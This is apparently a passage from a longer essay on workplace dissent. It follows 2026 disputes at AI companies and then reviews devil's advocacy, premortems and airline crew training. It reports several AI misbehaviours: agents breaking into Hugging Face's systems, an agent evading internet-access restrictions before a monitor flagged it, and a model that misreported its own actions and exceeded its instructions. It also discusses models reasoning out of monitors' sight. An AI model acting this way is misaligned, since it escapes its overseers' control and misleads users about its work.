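Most companies keep product plans secret, and AI companies have strong reasons to do the same. A rival that learned how a leading model works could save years of research. But outside safety researchers need some of that information to check whether a model is dangerous. In October 2026 it became public that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after a dispute over what they could share and how.

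Korbak and Balesni had studied how to monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning steps it writes out while it works on a problem. Some new designs might make models more capable but let them do more of this reasoning without writing it down. In the summer of 2026, Balesni and others at OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree not to pursue designs that would hide this reasoning from people.

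Korbak was also OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR was investigating how a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July. Korbak worried that METR would not get enough access, while a vice-president wanted to keep outsiders away from OpenAI's intellectual property. This account comes from *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

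On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of a leak. Later that month its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal. They had been writing to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who was helping METR with its investigation. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and all three researchers deny sharing such information outside the company. About a week after the phone searches, OpenAI called them to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

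OpenAI said on 1 October that the researchers had mishandled sensitive information, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. On 8 October the researchers published a letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies. OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. In the statement, which Financial Express reproduces, the company also said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would remain forgiving of honest mistakes.

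The researchers say they heard different reasons, none of them in writing.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports | The researcher's reply | OpenAI's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job | It did not link the dismissals to METR |
| Balesni | Disappearing messages on Signal | He had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets | It had not approved Signal, but this was not the only reason |
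| Wang | Opening an executive's email | The company gave her access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | It had no problem with the access itself |

In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had acted within "the working norms of the time". They said that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak was working on it, and that Balesni had kept his managers informed. They also argued that they had no motive to leak, because the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

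### What is not known

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. It has also not published evidence that any of them was the source of the leak. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the researchers broke a clear rule or followed a custom that the company later decided to punish.

Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk and wants more pressure on AI companies, thinks the stated reasons were probably a pretext. He finds them weak and notes that they differed from person to person even though OpenAI dismissed all three at the same time. That is some evidence for his view, but an investigation that began with one leak could also uncover three different violations. OpenAI's refusal to give details is consistent with both explanations, because employers often keep such matters private. Balesni himself said part of him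 hoped the cause was a badly run investigation, paranoia and lack of sleep, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

The disappearing messages are also hard to interpret. Korbak called them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they do protect secrets if someone steals a phone. But deleting messages also destroys evidence that might have convicted or cleared the senders.

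OpenAI had a similar dispute earlier, in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* recounts. Researchers who remember that dispute have more reason to be careful after the later one, although two disputes do not establish that the company uses secrecy rules against critics.

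### Why unclear rules deter people

If OpenAI dismissed the three for pressing safety concerns, its remaining staff have an obvious reason to keep quiet. Even if the company's account is entirely true, they have a reason to keep quiet as long as they don't know which actions led to the dismissals.

Suppose a researcher would normally send 50 messages to an outside evaluator during a project, and thinks each has a 1 in 500 chance of breaking a rule she does not know about. Her chance of breaking at least one rule is then about 10 per cent, or 1 per cent if she sends only five messages. If any breach would lead to a dismissal that costs her $3 million, sending only five saves her more than $250,000 on average. The evaluator then hears a tenth as much from her, although nobody has told her to stop talking and she may have nothing critical to say.

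Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he has an interest in the dispute, so it does not show how many people feel this way. OpenAI says spirited and highly critical debates about safety happen there every day. Both could be true, since an employee may argue freely with colleagues but avoid writing to an evaluator.

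A clear rule, even a strict one, would reduce the problem. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic's agreement with METR is that its employees should share information with METR's embedded staff except in listed categories, such as model designs. An employee who knows what is on the list can discuss everything else. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how its staff may work with outside organisations.

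They also feared OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to give evaluators less access. OpenAI later said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Outside assessment has continued, but embedded evaluators still depend partly on what employees are willing to tell them.

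### Optimism about repairs

Some employees may say nothing because they expect their company to deal with any problem that arises. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, made this argument in his Atlantic essay *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. According to Mint, he wrote that the company's approach to safety begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He thought the times called for a humility that does not come naturally to people who succeeded through extreme confidence.

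Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft its framework for dangerous capabilities, and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. He objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear, which the company calls iterative deployment. He wanted precautions closer to those of nuclear power and aviation, according to The Indian Express.

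OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage and secure, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Iterative deployment also lets millions of users find faults that no laboratory test would reveal. It works well as long as the company can undo the damage those faults cause. Past repairs are weak evidence that it always can, just as the shuttle's earlier safe flights were weak evidence that Challenger's last launch would be safe.

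If Robinson is right about the culture, a promise not to punish objections would prompt few warnings, because confident employees have no doubts to report. But his essay is one man's impression of a large company, and it does not establish how many of his colleagues were really optimistic and how many kept doubts to themselves.

### The less careful rival

A researcher who wants to delay a model may also hear that a less careful company would then get ahead. Anthropic uses a version of this argument. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company describes self-improving AI as central to its plans in its share filing and claims that it would lose to rivals without this technology. On his reading, the company will also not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

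Whether the argument is right depends on what the delay would achieve. Suppose a careful company and a careless one are equally likely to be first to build a powerful new model. The careful company's model would have a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster and the careless company's a 5 per cent chance, so the overall risk is 3.5 per cent. More testing would reduce the careful company's chance of being first from 50 to 40 per cent.

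| Careful company's risk after more testing | Overall risk | Is the delay worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 3.4 per cent | Yes |
| 1.5 per cent | 3.6 per cent | No |

The researcher who asks for the delay may know better than anyone how much the tests would reduce the risk, so her superiors need to hear her reasons before they can tell whether the argument about rivals applies. Staff at each company may also believe the other is the careless one, and at least one group must be wrong.

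### Loyalty to a mission

A sense of mission can make objections rarer, starting with who applies for a job. In the filing, Anthropic presents its mission of developing AI responsibly as an advantage in attracting talented staff, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. People who apply for that reason are likely to share some of the founders' beliefs, so the effect is the same as when a chief executive hires people who agree with him. An employee who thinks her company is the world's best chance of avoiding a disaster may also keep a complaint to herself because publicity would help its rivals.

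But loyalty can also make people speak up, as Hirschman argued. Korbak and colleagues described OpenAI as "much more than a job", and even after being dismissed they urged former colleagues to keep holding it to its mission. Other staff at AI companies have signed petitions for slower development, and Jacob Coxon resigned publicly from Anthropic in September 2026. Employees who joined to make AI safe have a reason to object, and a higher salary elsewhere would not resolve their concern.

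Wiblin argues that leaders of AI companies also worry about staff deciding that they work for the bad guys, because that would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need. This gives a researcher with rare skills and several job offers leverage in an argument with her superiors that the battery engineer lacks, because the engineer's company could replace her within a few months.

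## What happens when AI company staff object

In 2026 many researchers at AI companies challenged their executives in public. It is less clear how often they changed a decision, because a company can speak more cautiously about AI without delaying any of its models. Staff can also use their bargaining power to protect a leader, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023.

### OpenAI's board crisis

Ilya Sutskever was a co-founder, chief scientist and board member of OpenAI, so he had both inside information and a vote. Much of what he did became public through a lawsuit that co-founder Elon Musk brought against the company and Sam Altman. In May 2026 Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board that Altman had shown a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He had considered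 removing Altman for at least a year before the board voted, and had discussed it "for a long time" with Mira Murati, then chief technology officer.

His evidence filled a 52-page memo. In a sworn deposition in October 2025, he said he first told the independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, about his concerns, and they then asked for the memo. He sent it only to them, in a form of disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

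Sutskever was therefore as secretive as a junior employee might have been, although he had far more power. The independent directors' positions were not secure either. Toner had published an article in October 2023 that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, and at one point he had supported asking her to leave the board.

Secrecy made the memo harder to check. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. One claim about Altman's previous job passed from another executive to Murati, then to Sutskever, then to the directors, and Sutskever never asked the executive about it. Warnings often weaken as they pass from person to person, but an accusation can seem more certain when each person trusts the one before. Sutskever said he had since learned that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". The memo also covered a safety review of a new model, GPT-4 Turbo,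 and he testified that he realised in hindsight that he had not known whether Altman supported the review.

The accusations may still have been true. According to Fortune (2026), Toner testified that the directors had acted on a pattern of behaviour rather than a single event, and that the pattern concerned Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight".

After the board dismissed Altman, other executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless he came back. Sutskever, who disagreed, recalled Toner replying that letting this happen would be consistent with the company's mission. Many employees signed a letter demanding Altman's return. Sutskever signed it too, to try to preserve the company. Within days Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

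The directors had acted on a senior colleague's doubts. Their decision failed because it needed the consent of employees who had never seen the memo. A board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive is much less useful if the people the company depends on would leave with him.

### What the staff letter meant

Employees may have signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman, to protect their shares, under pressure from colleagues, or because they thought the board had made a mistake. Each explanation predicts a different pattern in who signed and when.

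| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Loyalty | People who had worked closely with Altman signed more often, and reading the memo would not have changed their minds |
| Financial interest | People with more equity at stake signed more often than colleagues in similar jobs |
| Pressure | Signatures came in bursts after managers or teammates asked for them, and fewer people would have backed Altman in a secret ballot |
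| Sincere judgement | People gave the same opinion in private, and good evidence that the company could survive without him would have changed it |

Suppose the board of a company with 100 employees removes the chief executive. Forty employees want him back and immediately sign a letter calling for his return. Another 30 have no strong opinion but sign when they see 40 names, because they don't want to look disloyal. The last 30 prefer the board's decision but sign when they see 70 names, because they expect to work for him again. Everyone has signed, although a secret ballot would have shown only 40 per cent support. The letter looks the same as it would if all 100 had wanted him back.

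Several explanations can be true of the same person. An employee with $2 million in shares has a financial interest, but she may also sincerely believe the company will collapse without its chief executive. It would help to compare her with a colleague who does the same job but joined last month and owns almost no shares. If both signed, money is a less likely explanation.

Sutskever's case shows that a signature on the letter reveals little about the signer's reasons. He had voted to remove Altman that same week, and he testified that he was not worried about losing his equity. By his account, he signed because of what he thought would happen to OpenAI without Altman, which did not require him to believe that Altman had been honest. Other signatories may also have thought Altman was flawed but indispensable. However, Sutskever gave this account years later and had reason to make his change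 of side look good.

### Pacing the Frontier

In "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026, employees of rival AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to create tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They were worried about AI systems taking over the research that produces the next AI systems. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, and they said that competition prevented any company from slowing down alone.

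*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), GitHub user akrolsmir's copy of the public list, showed 1,134 signatories on the day of publication, including 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Recruiters and salespeople signed the letter as well as researchers, so its support extended beyond a few prominent scientists.

Many of the signatories' leaders agreed with them, so although the signatories were speaking up, they were hardly dissenting from their chief executives. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

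Even so, 267 of the 2026 letter's signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have feared a manager who disagreed with the chief executive, and others may have feared a future employer or abuse from strangers. In 2024, all four current OpenAI employees who signed *A Right to Warn* did so anonymously. That letter attacked company practices, whereas the 2026 letter asked for something that company leaders supported, so the 867 named signatories in 2026 are not evidence that employees had become less afraid to criticise their companies.

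The list is even less informative about people who did not sign. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees two months later, so roughly a tenth of its staff signed on the first day. The rest included people who disagreed, people who had not yet heard of the letter, and people who agreed but chose not to sign. Nobody knows how many were in each group.

The signatories asked governments to act, so a company could endorse the letter without changing its plans for any model. OpenAI did pause some training that summer, but Altman attributed the pause to its agents breaking into Hugging Face. He called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", Axios reported. In August OpenAI paused parts of its work on the Astra model over cybersecurity concerns but promised to release it eventually, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). In both cases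 OpenAI gave the behaviour or capability of its systems as the reason, rather than the number of employees who wanted it to slow down.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the letter, resigned publicly on 8 September. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives", according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. He later said that his worry had built up gradually, that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack had increased it, and that eventually "it kind of snapped".

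"It's what we've all been saying," one of his former colleagues wrote in a group chat. Another wrote that it was good he had taken the group chat public. Several colleagues openly endorsed his concerns while still working at Anthropic. One of them, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also spoke out that week.

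The group chat suggests that these employees already knew others agreed with them, unlike a director who wrongly thinks she is the board's only doubter. They had been sharing their concerns with colleagues, much as credit union staff took problems to co-workers who could not solve them, and Coxon brought those concerns to a much larger audience. Connor Leahy, who works for a group that lobbies for AI regulation, said people had previously kept quiet because they were afraid of seeming too alarmist. Fears about reputation were also the most common kind in Milliken and colleagues' interviews.

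Coxon openly explained why he was leaving, so his departure combined exit and voice, which Hirschman described as alternatives. Anthropic still lost an internal critic. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who announced the new Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, suggested that people deciding whether to leave should also ask how they could use their leverage if they stayed.

After Coxon resigned, AI workers urged their top executives to pause development, and the executives changed what they said. Altman told an employee meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Four days after the resignation, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Coxon may have affected the essay's timing, but he is unlikely to have changed Amodei's mind on the principle, because Anthropic had called in June for a globally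 coordinated way to pause development and Amodei had signed the letter in July.

Altman's offer also let him continue if his rivals did. Two people familiar with the matter told The New York Times that AI companies feared breaking antitrust law if they agreed among themselves to slow down. An employee who heard the offer could reasonably welcome it and still want to know which training run the company would delay, and by how long.

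### What bargaining power can buy

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the best AI researchers are so scarce that competition for them has raised some pay packages to hundreds of millions of dollars. Some researchers also have favourable vesting schedules, so they would lose less by leaving. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that chief executives have to take safety seriously and accept regulation to keep them.

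Researchers and other employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. The company supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at a late stage, a bill in California on independent audits. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. At Anthropic, researchers complicated the company's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

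People in Washington who dislike the result also credit the researchers with influence. One source close to the administration told Curi that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. The source had no wish to flatter them, which makes the claim more credible, but blaming staff is also a convenient way to explain a failed negotiation. OpenAI said it bases its policy positions on what it sees in its own technology. Others close to the companies said executives had come to regard some regulation as inevitable and were trying to influence the details. If they are right, OpenAI might have supported the same bills without pressure from its researchers.

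These decisions were about laws and donations, not about training or releasing a model. Researchers may find them easier to change because giving in costs the company less. Suppose a company would lose $200 million if one leading researcher left, and ignoring her objection raises the chance that she leaves by 20 percentage points. Ignoring her then costs the company $40 million on average. The company should give in if she wants it to support an audit bill and doing so would cost $30 million. But it should refuse to delay a model if the delay would cost $1 billion, even though she may care much more about the model than about the bill.

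Thirty such researchers willing to act together could win the delay, because ignoring them would cost the company $1.2 billion on average. Researchers therefore have a reason to organise instead of objecting one at a time. OpenAI's executives used the same collective threat in 2023, when they told the directors that the company would not survive without Altman. The threat works equally well for good and bad causes, because its strength depends on what the company would lose, not on whether the researchers are right.

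Jerry Tworek, a senior researcher who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning, left in January 2026 after seven years at the company. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* reports that, according to people close to him, the leadership had rejected his requests for more computing power and staff, and the dispute ended in a stand-off with Pachocki. Tworek wanted to study how models could keep learning from new data, so the disagreement was about research rather than safety. Giving one project more computing power leaves less for others, so his departure does not show that OpenAI's leaders failed to listen to him.

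The risk of dismissal also remains, as the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 discovered.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. OpenAI made the announcement a day before its annual developer conference, where it had often launched products.

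Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems and a signatory of "Pacing the Frontier", said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done, and it was more likely to go beyond its instructions, carrying on without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. It was better than earlier models at persisting with difficult tasks, and Jain said there was a trade-off between persistence and staying within instructions.

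The researchers had an advantage over the engineers on the Challenger call, who lacked the data to show that a cold launch was unsafe. OpenAI's testers could give the old and new models the same kinds of tasks and compare the results, and a measured decline is harder to dismiss as one person's anxiety.

The public account leaves out who made the decision. Jain told the newspaper that the model did not quite meet OpenAI's standard, so "the company decided" not to launch it. That could mean that a safety team used its power to block the release, that Altman accepted a recommendation, or that everyone at a meeting agreed within minutes. It is also not public whether any executive had argued for releasing the model anyway. If none did, the researchers reported bad news and their leaders acted on it, but the case offers little evidence of what happens when a leader resists. A record of the decision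 that named the people on each side, and showed whether OpenAI had set its standard before seeing the results, would settle much of this.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Customers who give a model access to their files and accounts do not want it to exceed its instructions and misreport what it did. After a summer of security incidents, another soon after launch would have been especially embarrassing. A warning is easier to accept when it also protects the company's reputation, so the episode is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat an objection to a model that endangered outsiders but was popular with customers.

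The decision covered public release. OpenAI said it would work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be more capable. Many of the known security incidents had involved internal models that the company never intended to release, so a model withheld from customers could still escape control during testing.

The week before, OpenAI had separately paused training of its most capable models, which did not include GPT-6.1 Astra, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access and queried a public chatbot. A monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Scripps News' *OpenAI's new AI tool was too capable. Now its release is delayed*.

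### Complaints about executives in November 2026

Mills (2026) reports in *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. She relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the companies. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profit before safety. Several employees of leading AI companies, which Mills did not identify, thought executives were out of touch with how serious the risks had become.

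Being out of touch could mean that executives have not heard what the tests show. At Nokia, top managers believed their phones were nearly ready partly because people below them understated the delays. Being out of touch could also mean that executives have seen the results and find them less alarming than their staff do, or that they are alarmed but unwilling to give up the money or the lead over rivals. Altman and Amodei had both warned publicly about the dangers of AI, so they knew about the risk in general, but they may still have received softened accounts of particular tests. A company would need better reporting to fix that, but this would change little if executives already know the results and have decided to accept the risk.

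A spokesperson for OpenAI replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when doing so was costly. Anthropic said it had already delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow more time for security. The delay is better evidence than a promise, but the account comes from the company, which did not say whether employees had asked for it. Neither reply addressed the complaint that executives underestimate the danger.

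The number of sources a reporter finds cannot show how common such complaints are. At a company with 5,000 employees, she could find 50 sources if 1 per cent of staff were worried and all of them were willing to talk, or if 60 per cent were worried and one in 60 of those would talk. An anonymous survey of all employees would be more informative, particularly if it asked separately whether they had a concern, whether they had told an executive, and what happened next. It would also include junior staff and people outside research, who have less bargaining power than the scientists whom reporters usually quote.

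Even a chief executive who listened to every employee would have to overrule some of them, because the staff disagree about whether to repair the models or stop training. He may also know things they do not, such as how soon a rival will release a similar model. Outsiders can judge his decision better if he says what evidence would change his mind. OpenAI's condition for resuming training is as vague as Stockton Rush's plan for more dives in Titan, because OpenAI did not say which safeguards it needed or how it would test them.

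## Meeting procedures that bring out dissent

A chief executive can change how his team discusses a plan without changing anyone's pay or powers. He can ask for opinions before giving his own, have someone argue against the plan, or, before it begins, ask everyone to imagine that it has failed and explain why. These procedures make him more likely to hear doubts, but he can still ignore them.

### Written opinions before discussion

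Before the meeting, each team member writes down an estimate, such as the chance that a launch will go wrong, and the main reason for it. Someone other than the leader collects the notes and shows them all at once. The most junior person then speaks first, and the leader speaks last.

When people write down their estimates and doubts before the leader gives an opinion, they can't shift their estimates towards the leader's. Revealing the notes at the same time helps people who are each waiting for someone else to object. Writing also makes it more likely that a fact only one person knows reaches the others.

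The best evidence for having the leader speak last is Carrie Leana's experiment on directive leaders, though it did not test written notes.

Speaking last achieves little if everyone already knows what the leader wants. By a July meeting, for example, staff know the view of a chief executive who has defended a 1 September launch since the spring. He can still learn something by asking for an estimate on which he has not stated a view, such as the expected rate of overheating, instead of asking whether to launch.

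### Devil's advocates and structured debate

A leader can assign someone to be a devil's advocate, who attacks the plan regardless of their own opinion of it. The team then revises the plan to meet the criticisms. In dialectical inquiry, a more elaborate form of this method, half the team sets out the plan and its assumptions, and the other half builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions. The two halves debate until they agree which assumptions to keep. Because criticism is part of the job, critics should have less to fear.

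Both methods seem to work better than a discussion that aims only at consensus. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) reports experiments in which groups that used either method produced better recommendations than their members had on average, while consensus groups did not.

Researchers disagree about whether dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy works better. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), business students and experienced managers ran simulated companies, and dialectical inquiry left them in a better long-term position than either of the other two methods tested. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro studied 25 groups in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer.

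Assigned critics do worse than sincere ones when researchers compare the two. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case with other people whose arguments were preprogrammed. In some groups, one person argued for a higher award because she believed in it. In others, she did so because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Her arguments were identical in both cases, so any difference in the participants' thinking had to come from what they believed about her sincerity.

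Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison with sincere dissent, a devil's advocate mostly prompted people to think of more support for the view they already held. In their own experiment, they counted and rated the solutions that groups proposed. They compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates: one who believed the assigned position, one who believed the opposite, and one whose opinion nobody knew. The sincere dissenter did better than all three, because being told to argue a position cost even a devil's advocate who believed it some of her influence.

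In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Charlan Nemeth says that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending to disagree. They can learn something about the strength of their case from whether a sincere opponent changes her mind, but not from someone who is playing a role.

Most of these participants were students, but Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found a similar pattern among 201 employees and managers. They formed groups of three that either agreed from the start or contained a real minority, and asked some groups to use a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their first choice.

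A leader who knows that someone on his staff doubts the plan should invite that person to the meeting instead of assigning a devil's advocate. If the team really does agree, a devil's advocate is the second-best option. The role becomes a ritual when the same person plays it every time, or when colleagues praise his performance and move on. A chief executive can also use the role to make a sincere objection look like part of the exercise.

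### Imagining that the plan has failed

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem, which he describes in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). After the team has heard the plan, the leader announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those that would normally seem impolite to mention. Each person then reads out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, until the list is complete. Afterwards the project manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan. The exercise can take less than half an hour at the research organisation MITRE, according to McDermott (2023).

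Someone who predicts failure in an ordinary meeting seems disloyal, but in a premortem the leader begins by asking everyone to assume the plan has failed, and colleagues admire whoever explains the failure best. Klein describes a man who sat silently through a long meeting about software for planning air campaigns, then pointed out in the premortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers turned out to have a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention.

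Klein wrote that a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that imagining an event has already occurred increases people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Many advocates of the premortem repeat this figure. But Collins points out in *The premortem* that the study counted the reasons people gave and did not assess their quality. People gave about 30 per cent more reasons when they imagined that an event had certainly happened than when they imagined that it might, but the extra reasons could all be trivial.

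Later studies that Collins summarises give better support. In 2016 Gallop and Bischoff gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Teams had 45 minutes to find risks, by premortem or by brainstorming, and experts scored the results. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed better changes. They were also more likely to find the rare, serious risks that people had missed in the real project the exercise was based on.

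In 2010 Veinott and colleagues asked 178 students to assess a plan for a flu lockdown. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. That is reassuring if the solutions work, but the students did not carry any of them out. A management team could likewise regain confidence by proposing solutions without changing the plan.

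Teams seem to have trouble acting on the problems they find in their own plans. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams on year-long projects to make a video game. On average, the teams listed 17.8 reasons their project might fail and 16.7 remedies. One common reason was that the game was too complex, yet surprisingly few teams simplified it. The torpedo teams may have done better because they had no attachment to the plan they were improving.

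*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) describes four studies with 2,345 people who were predicting sports results, pursuing health goals or solving anagrams. A premortem lowered participants' confidence, but it also led them to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. Those who did a premortem did no more to improve their results than other participants. They worked alone, so no colleagues could challenge these explanations.

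People who use premortems tend to review them more favourably. EFCOG, a group of contractors at American nuclear sites, looked at 39 premortems at the Savannah River Site and strongly favoured the method, but the contractors were judging their own practice. According to Capital Allocators' *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis*, Klein complained of misuse in *Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid*, a paper on Wall Street he wrote with two co-authors. Comparing the plan before and after a premortem is one test of whether the exercise was more than a ritual.

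### How airlines trained crews to challenge captains

On 27 March 1977 two Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. The captain of the KLM aircraft, one of the airline's senior instructors, had started to take off without clearance. His flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was off the runway. The captain said emphatically that it was, and nobody pressed him. In December 1978 the captain of a United Airlines flight circled near Portland, Oregon, while dealing with a landing-gear problem. His crew mentioned the fuel but did not insist, and the aircraft ran out and crashed, killing ten people.

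NASA held a workshop on such accidents in 1979, and United began training whole crews soon afterwards. The training, now called crew resource management, teaches captains to ask for information and junior officers to challenge them. In one common method, the challenge becomes more forceful over four steps. A first officer worried about fuel might begin with a question ("How much fuel do we have left?") and then state the danger ("We'll run out in ten minutes"). If the captain still does nothing, she tells him what to do ("Captain, we need to land now"), and as a last resort she takes control.

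The steps are meant for cases where a junior person hints at a problem, the senior person misses the hint, and the junior person assumes that he heard it and decided otherwise. Because the sequence is fixed, she knows what to say next, and he knows that a second, blunter sentence is part of the procedure and not an insult.

Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of the training in 2001. Crews generally liked it, learned from it and behaved more as they had been taught, but the reviewers could not establish whether the training had made flying safer.

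Fatal accidents are too rare to show easily whether the training prevents them. Suppose an airline would average one fatal accident every four years without the training and one every eight years with it. Over 20 years, that would be an average of 5 accidents without it and 2.5 with it, a difference that chance could produce. Aircraft and warning systems also improved over the same decades, so the long fall in accident rates doesn't show how much the training contributed.

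Companies can copy the wording pilots use more easily than the conditions pilots work under. Pilots practise in simulators, their employers require them to speak up, and the captain would die in the same crash. A first officer can also take the controls, which is the fourth step. The battery engineer can follow the first three steps with her manager, but she has no equivalent of taking the controls.

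### Leaders who ask for criticism

A leader can ask his staff to criticise him, or tell them about criticism he has already received. In a field experiment, Constantinos Coutifaris and Adam Grant randomly assigned leaders to do one or the other. A year later, teams whose leaders had shared criticism of themselves felt more psychologically safe, but asking for criticism had no such lasting effect.

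When Coutifaris and Grant returned for interviews after another year, they found that leaders who had asked for feedback had sometimes become defensive or failed to act on it, and the practice had faded. Leaders who had disclosed their own faults found it natural to continue, and their staff had begun to do the same. This fits the distinction between fear and futility as reasons for silence. Leaders who ask for feedback raise hopes that they must then meet, while leaders who admit their faults show at once that they can hear something unpleasant without punishing anyone.

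The experiment measured how safe people felt, not whether they stopped a bad decision. A leader can undermine the method by admitting only to flattering faults, such as working too hard.

### Betting on the outcome

In an internal prediction market, employees trade securities whose value depends on a future event. If a security that pays $1 when the battery launches on time trades at 60 cents, the price implies a chance of about 60 per cent. An engineer who thinks the chance is only 30 per cent can bet against it and expect to gain 30 cents. Because she is paid for being right about the launch, the market removes the incentive to match her manager's opinion, which is central to Prendergast's theory.

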